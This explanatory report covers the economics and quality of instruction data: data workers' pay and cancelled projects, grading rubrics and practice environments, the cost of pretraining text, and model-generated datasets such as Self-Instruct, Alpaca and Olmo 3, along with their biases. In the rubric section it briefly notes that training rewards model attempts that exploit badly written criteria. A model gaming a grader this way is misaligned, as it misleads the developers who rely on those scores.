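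A project that relies on volunteers can't easily control what they write. The volunteer project Aya received 14,597 contributions in Malagasy but only 79 in Kurdish, and one person wrote all the Zulu examples. In 12 languages, the five most active contributors wrote everything. Developers who need a particular language or kind of expertise will therefore often have to pay for it. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a model trained partly on these data, calls human-written examples "far more expensive to collect" than the alternatives.

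### Advertised and actual pay in 2026

Most current pay figures come from job advertisements, which show the pay a company offers but not how many hours of work it provides. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report on specialists' rates. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* covers the wider market and gives the median of 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026. The lowest rate in the table comes from one listing, AITraining.jobs' *Data Annotator at micro1, $6–$10/hr*, which was open to people in most countries.

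| Work | Advertised hourly rate |
|---|---|
| General data annotation, one listing | $6–$10 |
| All listings, median | $50 |
| Software engineering | up to $120 |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 |
| Civil rights law | up to $400 |

The highest rate is at least 40 times the lowest, but expertise explains only part of the difference. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares what platforms advertise for the same kind of work. Among law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. In a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one.

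Figures for actual payments are rarer. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, reports that the data company Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each per day, or less than three hours' work at $50 an hour. Many contractors must therefore work short hours, earn less than $50 an hour, or both.

### Cancelled projects and shorter deadlines

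Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for an investigation in The Verge and New York Magazine, also published in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One writer's first project for Mercor stopped two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money to rent a flat. A later project was almost the same but harder, and it paid $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, requirements rose while time limits and pay fell.

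Another contractor described working some hours without pay. Mercor's software recorded his activity to the second, and the company could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. He was afraid of losing the work, so he turned the software off while he read instructions and whenever he passed the time limit. If a task pays $50 an hour for up to three and a half hours but takes five, the worker earns $175, or $35 an hour. The recorded price of an example can therefore be lower than the cost of the labour that went into it.

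Short deadlines may also harm the data. A retail specialist had to write requests that a model would fail to carry out. The time allowed for each one fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots how to improve her requests, although the data companies strictly forbid this. A developer who pays for human expertise may then receive text partly written by a model.

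Other accounts are similar, though people who agree to speak to a journalist may have had worse experiences than most. Longreads (2026) excerpted one in which a screenwriter named Fowler was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes accusations of underpayment and wage theft against outsourcing companies in the same business.

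In a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman and cited by Futurism, about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the past year, and almost a quarter relied on public assistance. These figures cover data workers in general, so they may not describe the specialists who write instruction data.

### From sample answers to practice environments

People wrote sample answers for the supervised stage of InstructGPT. Annotators still write these, but companies now also pay for ways to judge a model's own attempts. A program can check whether code runs, but there is no simple test for whether a financial analysis is good. Dzieza reports that AI companies have paid billions of dollars in total for professionals to write detailed grading criteria, known as rubrics. A rubric for a hospital discharge letter might give one point for naming each new medicine and another for giving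 the correct dose.

A sample answer gives the model one text to imitate, whereas a rubric can score any number of attempts during reinforcement learning. A rubric can therefore be better value even if it takes longer to write. A mistake in a rubric can also do more harm, because training will reward every attempt that exploits a badly written criterion.

Companies also pay for practice environments, in which a model has to work with realistic documents and software. In one version, which Mercor calls "world-building", a team of professionals acts out a business project using its own email accounts, calendars and chat software. One project involved a fictional mining company deciding whether to enter the data-centre business. The team produces a hundred or more files, such as meeting notes and financial forecasts. A second team then looks for requests that a model fails to carry out in this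 setting, and writes rubrics and sample answers for them.

In the budget formula, such an environment has a very high c, but many requests can share it, so writing more requests for an existing environment may be better value than building another. The model still needs to practise in different environments, though, and the name given to one team, "management consulting world number 133", suggests that companies are buying large numbers of them. These reports show that the work has changed, but not what share of spending now goes to each kind of work.

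### Paying the writers of pretraining text

Instruction data are a small part of the text a model learns from. Developers took most of the rest from the web, usually without paying the people who wrote it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimated what it would cost to have people write from scratch the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024.

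The estimate assumes that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A word then costs about a fifth of a cent, and a trillion words cost about $2.1 billion. Even at that rate, the data for every model in the estimate would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model, and often hundreds of times as much. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

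Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures. Their rate of thirty words a minute is a typing speed, which leaves almost no time for thought or research. By their method, *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. A 200-word answer would cost about 43 cents by the same method, compared with $20 in the illustration above, which allows for higher pay, slower writing and review.

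The paper discusses several objections to paying writers. One is that a model learns from text much as a person does, and an engineer who reads a blog post about programming and later gets promoted doesn't owe the blogger a share of the raise. A related legal argument is that training counts as fair use under US copyright law because it turns the text into something new. Courts had not settled this when the paper came out.

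Another objection is that if payment were compulsory, only the richest companies could train large models. The paper's figures support this concern. For eight of ten companies, the data would have cost more than 10% of annual revenue, and for three the cost would have exceeded annual revenue. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties as one way to spread the payments over time.

The cost of rewriting a text is also a poor measure of what its writer is owed. Counting words gives an advertisement the same value as a textbook passage of equal length, and a newspaper may already have paid the journalist whose article a developer used. The estimate is good evidence that models depend on a huge amount of human work that developers did not pay for, but weaker evidence of how much they should pay or to whom.

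### ADAPT and the division of a training budget

Kandpal and Raffel also call for research on how to divide a fixed sum between data and computation. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2025), in *ADAPT*, study a narrower problem, which is how to divide a fixed amount of training among tasks when the examples already exist. Developers usually give every task an equal share or a share proportional to its size. ADAPT instead learns the shares during training by repeating these steps:

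1. It combines the losses on the training tasks according to their current shares and makes a trial update to the model.
2. It measures the updated model's loss on separate validation examples from each task.
3. It changes the shares in the direction that would have made the worst of these losses smaller.
4. It stops when training has used up a set number of tokens.

To combine the validation losses v₁, v₂ and so on, the method uses

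J = τ log(e^(v₁/τ) + e^(v₂/τ) + …)

With two tasks whose losses are 1 and 2, and the paper's setting of τ = 0.3, J is about 2.01. The average loss is 1.5, so J depends almost entirely on the task with the higher loss. Another term rewards dividing the training evenly among tasks, to keep the method from putting all of it into one difficult task.

Kadasi and colleagues tested ADAPT on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using the 20 largest task types in Super-NaturalInstructions and budgets of 1%, 5% and 10% of about 457 million tokens. ADAPT had the highest average score on 11 outside benchmarks in four of the nine combinations of model and budget, and one of the two fixed divisions had the highest in the other five. The differences were typically 0.3 points or less. For example, with the Qwen model and the largest budget, ADAPT scored 21.78 and the better fixed division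 scored 21.66.

ADAPT's advantage in training speed looks much larger. It needed 4% to 38% of the tokens to match the lowest validation loss that the fixed divisions reached. But ADAPT uses validation losses to choose the shares, so comparing validation losses favours it. The token count in the published algorithm also leaves out the validation examples and the computation needed to adjust the shares. The lower loss hardly improved the benchmark scores.

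One reason may be that the learned division was close to equal. For the Gemma model with the smallest budget, the same calculation that reduced WebGPT's 56 contractors to about 18 equal ones gives 19.7 equal tasks out of a possible 20.

A developer buying new data could not use ADAPT to plan the whole purchase, because it needs training and validation examples of every task before it starts. It also treats all tokens as equally expensive. With human-written data, an hour of a lawyer's time may cost as much as several days of general annotation, so a developer would have to compare the improvement from each task with its price.

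## Instruction data written by models

A language model can write an instruction and its answer for about a cent, compared with $20 for a human-written example at the invented prices used above. Developers generate this data in two main ways. They can have a model invent new instructions from a few human-written ones and then answer them. Or, if they already have instructions, they can have a stronger model, the teacher, answer them and train a weaker model, the student, on the answers. Many projects combine the two.

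### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used the first method to tune GPT-3 on its own output. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one example. They then repeated these steps:

1. **Instructions.** A prompt lists eight existing instructions, six by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continues the list.
2. **Type of task.** GPT-3 judges whether each new instruction is a classification task.
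3. **Examples.** For most tasks, GPT-3 writes an input and then the answer. For classification, it writes the label first and then an input to fit, because the usual order tends to favour one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences.
4. **Filtering.** Software discards an instruction if its ROUGE-L overlap with any existing one is 70 or more out of 100, or if it mentions images or graphs. It also removes examples that are repeated or plainly broken. The remaining tasks join the pool for the next round.

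This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples for about $600 in fees, or 0.7 cents per example. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on them cost another $338.

The data contained many errors. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Every part was valid in 54% of the examples.

Training on these data still raised GPT-3's zero-shot score on the 119 Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. The size of the gain is misleading, because untuned GPT-3 often wrote repetitive text and did not stop. In the earlier experiments, untuned GPT-3 scored 45.0 on the same tasks when the prompt included two solved examples. Much of the gain therefore probably came from better access to abilities GPT-3 already had.

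Wang and colleagues wrote 252 requests that people might make at work or at home, and rated several models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. GPT-3 tuned on its own output did much better than versions tuned on 50,000 human-labelled examples from Super-NaturalInstructions or the T0 collection. It came within five percentage points of an early version of InstructGPT. For everyday requests, the range of the generated tasks seems to have mattered more than their errors.

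### Alpaca and stronger teachers

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from the same 175 seeds but had a stronger model, OpenAI's DaVinci-003, write 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them took three hours on eight graphics cards and cost less than $100.

Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca with DaVinci-003, the model that had generated its training data, in a blind test. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and DaVinci-003's 89 times. The test was small and covered only single requests, and the team noticed that Alpaca made false statements more often than DaVinci-003. For instance, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the capital is Dodoma.

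At $20 each, 52,000 human-written examples would have cost just over $1 million. But DaVinci-003 could write good answers partly because OpenAI had already paid people to train it, and Alpaca's low price leaves out that work. Self-Instruct relied less on this kind of work because it used a base model. When Wang and colleagues had DaVinci-003 rewrite the answers in their data, the tuned model's results improved by 10%.

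### Generated data in current open models

Models now write nearly all the answers in some open instruction datasets. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues paired existing prompts with reasoning and answers from other models. According to their description of the sources, QwQ-32B wrote the responses for about 78% of the 2.27 million examples used for the 7-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote those for about 12%. Nearly all the other examples came from two ready-made collections.

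People wrote many of the requests, including those from the volunteer projects OpenAssistant and Aya. DeepSeek-R1 wrote new answers to these requests, replacing the answers that volunteers had spent months writing and reviewing.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger NVIDIA model with a wider range of teachers. The table shows some of the model's supervised fine-tuning data.

| Kind of data | Amount | Models that wrote the answers | Main check |
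|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without proofs | 3.7 million | two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 | none described |
| Competitive programming | 3.5 million | gpt-oss-120b | discarding poor attempts |
| Circuit design | 1.2 million | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b | syntax checks and human-written criteria |
| Work in a computer terminal | 370,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | none described |
| Code for graphics chips | 100,000 | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b | compiling, testing and timing the code |
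| Chat | not given | GLM-5 | a reward model chooses the best answer |

For chat data, GLM-5 also writes the user's messages. Starting from a real person's request, it generates follow-up questions or challenges to the answer, following strategies that NVIDIA's staff wrote.

### Costs that remain

Generation makes writing cheap, but someone still has to check the result. The earlier formula for the price of a usable example, p = (w + r) / a, shows how much this matters. In Self-Instruct, w was 0.7 cents and a, the share of fully valid examples, was 0.54. If a person reviewed every example for $5, as in the earlier illustration, each valid one would cost

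(0.007 + 5) / 0.54 = $9.27

That is nearly half the price of a human-written example, although having a model write the text costs almost nothing. The large saving therefore depends on either using faulty data or replacing human reviewers with software.

Software can check model-written data well when there is a clear test. For graphics-chip code, NVIDIA generated several programs for each request, discarded those that failed to compile or gave wrong results, and kept the fastest of the rest. It checked translated safety examples by translating them back into English and comparing them with the originals, and removed 10% to 15% of the examples in each language. For a chat answer or a legal opinion, the only cheap check is usually the judgement of another model, which may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text.

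Generating long reasoning traces also costs more than generating Alpaca's short answers. Generating one trace for each of 2.27 million examples would cost about $23,000, assuming for illustration that traces average 10,000 tokens and the teacher costs $1 per million tokens. Developers often generate more than they keep. Ettinger and colleagues sampled up to 16 answers per programming problem and removed incorrect ones using tests written by GPT-4.1. Generating solutions this way is still far cheaper than paying people to write millions of them.

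Good questions can be harder to generate than good answers. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) reports that a student model did much better on every dataset when trained on examples generated by a teacher model than on the same number of original ones. But on the game of making 24 from given numbers, the student did slightly better when the teacher answered the original questions than when it wrote both questions and answers. NVIDIA worked with data vendors to obtain search tasks hard enough to need 50 to 100 searches each.

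Licences restrict what developers can do with generated data. Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research partly because OpenAI's terms in 2023 prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models. LLaMA's licence also ruled out commercial use. A company that spent $600 copying the method could not have sold the resulting model without breaching these terms.

Current developers face similar restrictions. NVIDIA wanted to use a public set of more than 97,000 research sessions written by gpt-oss-120b, but kept only about 21,700 because the sources in the rest were not cleared for commercial use. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an NVIDIA dataset that was written largely by Qwen and DeepSeek models, so anyone who releases a model trained on it must follow the licences of those families. Every teacher in the table above has openly available weights, which may partly reflect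 such concerns. However, the team behind Olmo 3, an open model, says that its instruction data draw on both open and closed models.

A project also needs a teacher that can do the task. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V3.2's strong score on a benchmark of terminal tasks as the reason for choosing it as the teacher. A benchmark score is a reasonable starting point, but in the OpenThoughts experiments the higher-scoring model was not always the better teacher. If no available model can do the task, developers have to pay experts or let the student learn from its own attempts.

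### Imitating style and imitating reasoning

Alpaca nearly tied with the model that generated its training data, which suggested that anyone could cheaply copy a leading model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this by training models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Their broad dataset consisted mostly of conversations that users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

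On tests with definite answers, however, the broad data did not improve the students' general knowledge, programming or recall of facts, and adding more of it did not help. The researchers also had ChatGPT write roughly 6,000 short factual questions and answers, modelled on ten from the Natural Questions dataset. The table shows accuracy on that dataset, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
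|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

Narrow imitation closed more than half of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT, while broad imitation widened it. Answer format probably explains some of both results. The scoring required an exact match, so a model trained to write chatty paragraphs could lose points for a correct answer, and one trained to answer in a few words had an advantage.

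The student models learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the student with the most training data did 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily mistake this confidence for accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model would help far more than further imitation.

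More recent student models have gained abilities that such tests can measure. After Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the updated s1K, it scored 64.4% on AIME 2024 and 62.0% on GPQA-Diamond. The s1 team had measured 26.7% and 49.0% for the model before this training. The teams may have tested slightly differently, but this could hardly explain a difference of almost 38 points on AIME. Better style would not raise these scores either, because the answers are either right or wrong.

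There are three likely reasons why these students did so much better than Gudibande and colleagues' students:

- **The answers contain procedures.** An answer that names a singer teaches one fact, whereas the steps in a reasoning trace can help with other problems.
- **The base models are better.** Newer models have seen much more mathematics in pretraining, which may be why the LIMO examples helped an older model so much less.
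- **The training is closer to the tests.** Mathematical traces mostly improve mathematics and related reasoning. This fits the success of narrow imitation in 2023.

The newer results therefore support much of the 2023 paper's argument, including its emphasis on base models. But reasoning traces have turned out to be much better to imitate than ordinary conversations. Facts may still be hard to teach this way. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 94.4% on MATH but only 20.8% on PopQA, a test of factual recall. This is weak evidence without scores from before the training.

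Imitating a stronger model can also stop helping while that model is still well ahead. Ettinger and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks and trained it further on answers from Qwen3-32B, which averaged 83.2. The student's average fell to 64.5. The researchers suspect that Qwen's answers were worse than those the student had already learned from. The student may also have needed longer to adjust to the new answers, since Ren and colleagues saw scores fall early in training and then recover.

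The same answers were useful in preference training. The researchers paired each one with an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a much weaker model, and trained Olmo 3 with DPO to prefer the better of the two, which raised its average score to 72.9. Olmo 3 could still learn from the teacher's answers, but training it to copy them no longer worked well.

### Bias in model-written examples

Replacing people with a model removes the biases of individual annotators but introduces the model's own. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) compared the two by recreating part of SNLI, a textual-entailment dataset, with GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. They gave the models almost the same instructions as the original crowd workers, who saw a caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

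They then trained BERT to guess the label from the new sentence without the caption. If the sentences contained no clues to the label, BERT would do no better than random guessing, which is right a third of the time. Its accuracy was 72% on the human-written data and between 86% and 96% on the three model-written sets, so by this measure the model-written data was much more biased.

The clues were often single words. For a caption about two women hiking, GPT-4's false sentence was "Two women are swimming in a pool." The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in the data GPT-4 wrote. Roughly a third of its 44,500 or so false sentences must have contained "swimming", while the most common giveaway in the human-written false sentences, "sleeping", appeared in only about 3%.

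This problem is visible only across the whole dataset, because each sentence about swimming is a good answer on its own. Checking the labels would not have revealed it, since the researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, slightly more than the 92.7% for the human-written data. Llama 2 also overused "someone" and "catch", words it took from the example in its prompt, much as crowd workers copied "how long" from their guidelines.

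Using several models may not solve this, because their outputs share some patterns. A BERT model trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones. The model-written data also contained gender stereotypes similar to those in SNLI, such as linking men with violence, work and physical activity. The models were older and the researchers did not filter the output, so the exact figures may not apply to current datasets.

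The concentration of writers is still a concern in current data. WebGPT's 56 contractors were equivalent to about 18 contributing equally. The same calculation gives about 1.6 for Olmo 3 Think, if each ready-made collection counts as one writer. A model can vary its style more than most people can, so this figure makes the data seem more uniform than it is. But a habit of QwQ-32B could still affect more than three-quarters of the examples.

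Bias can also enter when models judge text instead of writing it. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models' labels match some groups of people better than others. Three models labeled comments and emails from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. All four datasets record each human annotator's gender and education, and three also record race.

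The differences between groups were small, with estimated probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55, and they changed direction between datasets. The models agreed more often with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more often with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the human annotators predicted the models' agreement far better than demographics did. The researchers measured it as

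entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) / log n

where each p is the share of annotators who chose a label and n is the number of labels. With two labels, the entropy is 0 if everyone agrees, about 0.47 if nine in ten do, and 1 if the annotators are evenly split.

Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing groups is not a substantial concern when models label data. That is reassuring about the broad groups they tested, but dividing people into white and non-white could hide differences within each group. Having a model give a disputed comment a single label also discards the disagreement, as a majority vote does. Within each dataset, the three models' labels generally leaned towards the same groups, so combining them would not cancel the slant.

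These two studies measure different kinds of bias. Model-written text can be more slanted than human text in its wording and choice of examples, while models' judgements show no consistent preference for one demographic group. Neither study covers the full range of opinions in instruction data. Training on Alpaca's model-written answers made other models more supportive on political questions. Developers look for some slants of this kind. Ettinger and colleagues removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values and answers that mentioned other developers.

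### Repetition and forced variety

Adding more generated instructions can barely improve a model, even when they look varied. In Self-Instruct, instructions that used one of the 20 most common verbs with one of its four most common objects made up only 14% of the total. Yet the tuned model's ratings on everyday requests barely improved after about 16,000 instructions. The filter compared words, so it would accept two requests with the same meaning if they were worded differently enough.

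One remedy is to use real people's requests and generate only the answers. Gudibande and colleagues found that each user's request in their broad dataset overlapped by an average of 8% with the most similar other request, compared with 61% in a sample of Super-NaturalInstructions of similar size. The chat data for both Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra starts from real users' requests.

Real requests may be scarce for a specialised task, so another remedy is to force a model to vary the ones available. TCIA, the method that Ma and colleagues developed at Zoom, treats an instruction as a basic request with a set of conditions. For example, a request for a travel advertisement might have to mention the scenery and stay under 200 words. The method works as follows:

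1. A language model separates the request from its conditions.
2. Software repeatedly adds, removes or replaces a condition, taking new ones from similar tasks in a large public dataset.
3. A language model turns each new combination back into an ordinary instruction and checks that nothing is missing.
4. Other checks remove contradictory or irrelevant instructions.
5. Several models answer each instruction, and a model judge chooses the best answer.

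After one round, the average embedding distance between TCIA's instructions was about 0.85, compared with 0.79 for the more repetitive WizardLM. TCIA's average was still about 0.80 after three rounds. Training on the TCIA data improved open models by an average of 8.7% on four of Zoom's own tasks without lowering their general ability. This is weak evidence that variety alone caused the improvement, because outsiders cannot repeat those tests and better selection of answers may have contributed.

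Research on pretraining gives another reason to keep some human text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that mixing generated text with web pages consistently gave better results than using generated text alone. Most of the improvement was in understanding ordinary language, and the paper attributes it partly to the web's greater linguistic variety.

*It's All Training* (2026) shows that models trained from scratch on synthetic text alone can learn to follow instructions without separate instruction tuning. A 600-million-parameter model trained on web pages gave no valid answers without instruction tuning, and even with it scored at least ten points lower than a model of the same design trained on synthetic text. The synthetic text drew on sources such as Wikipedia, so much of its content still came from human writing.
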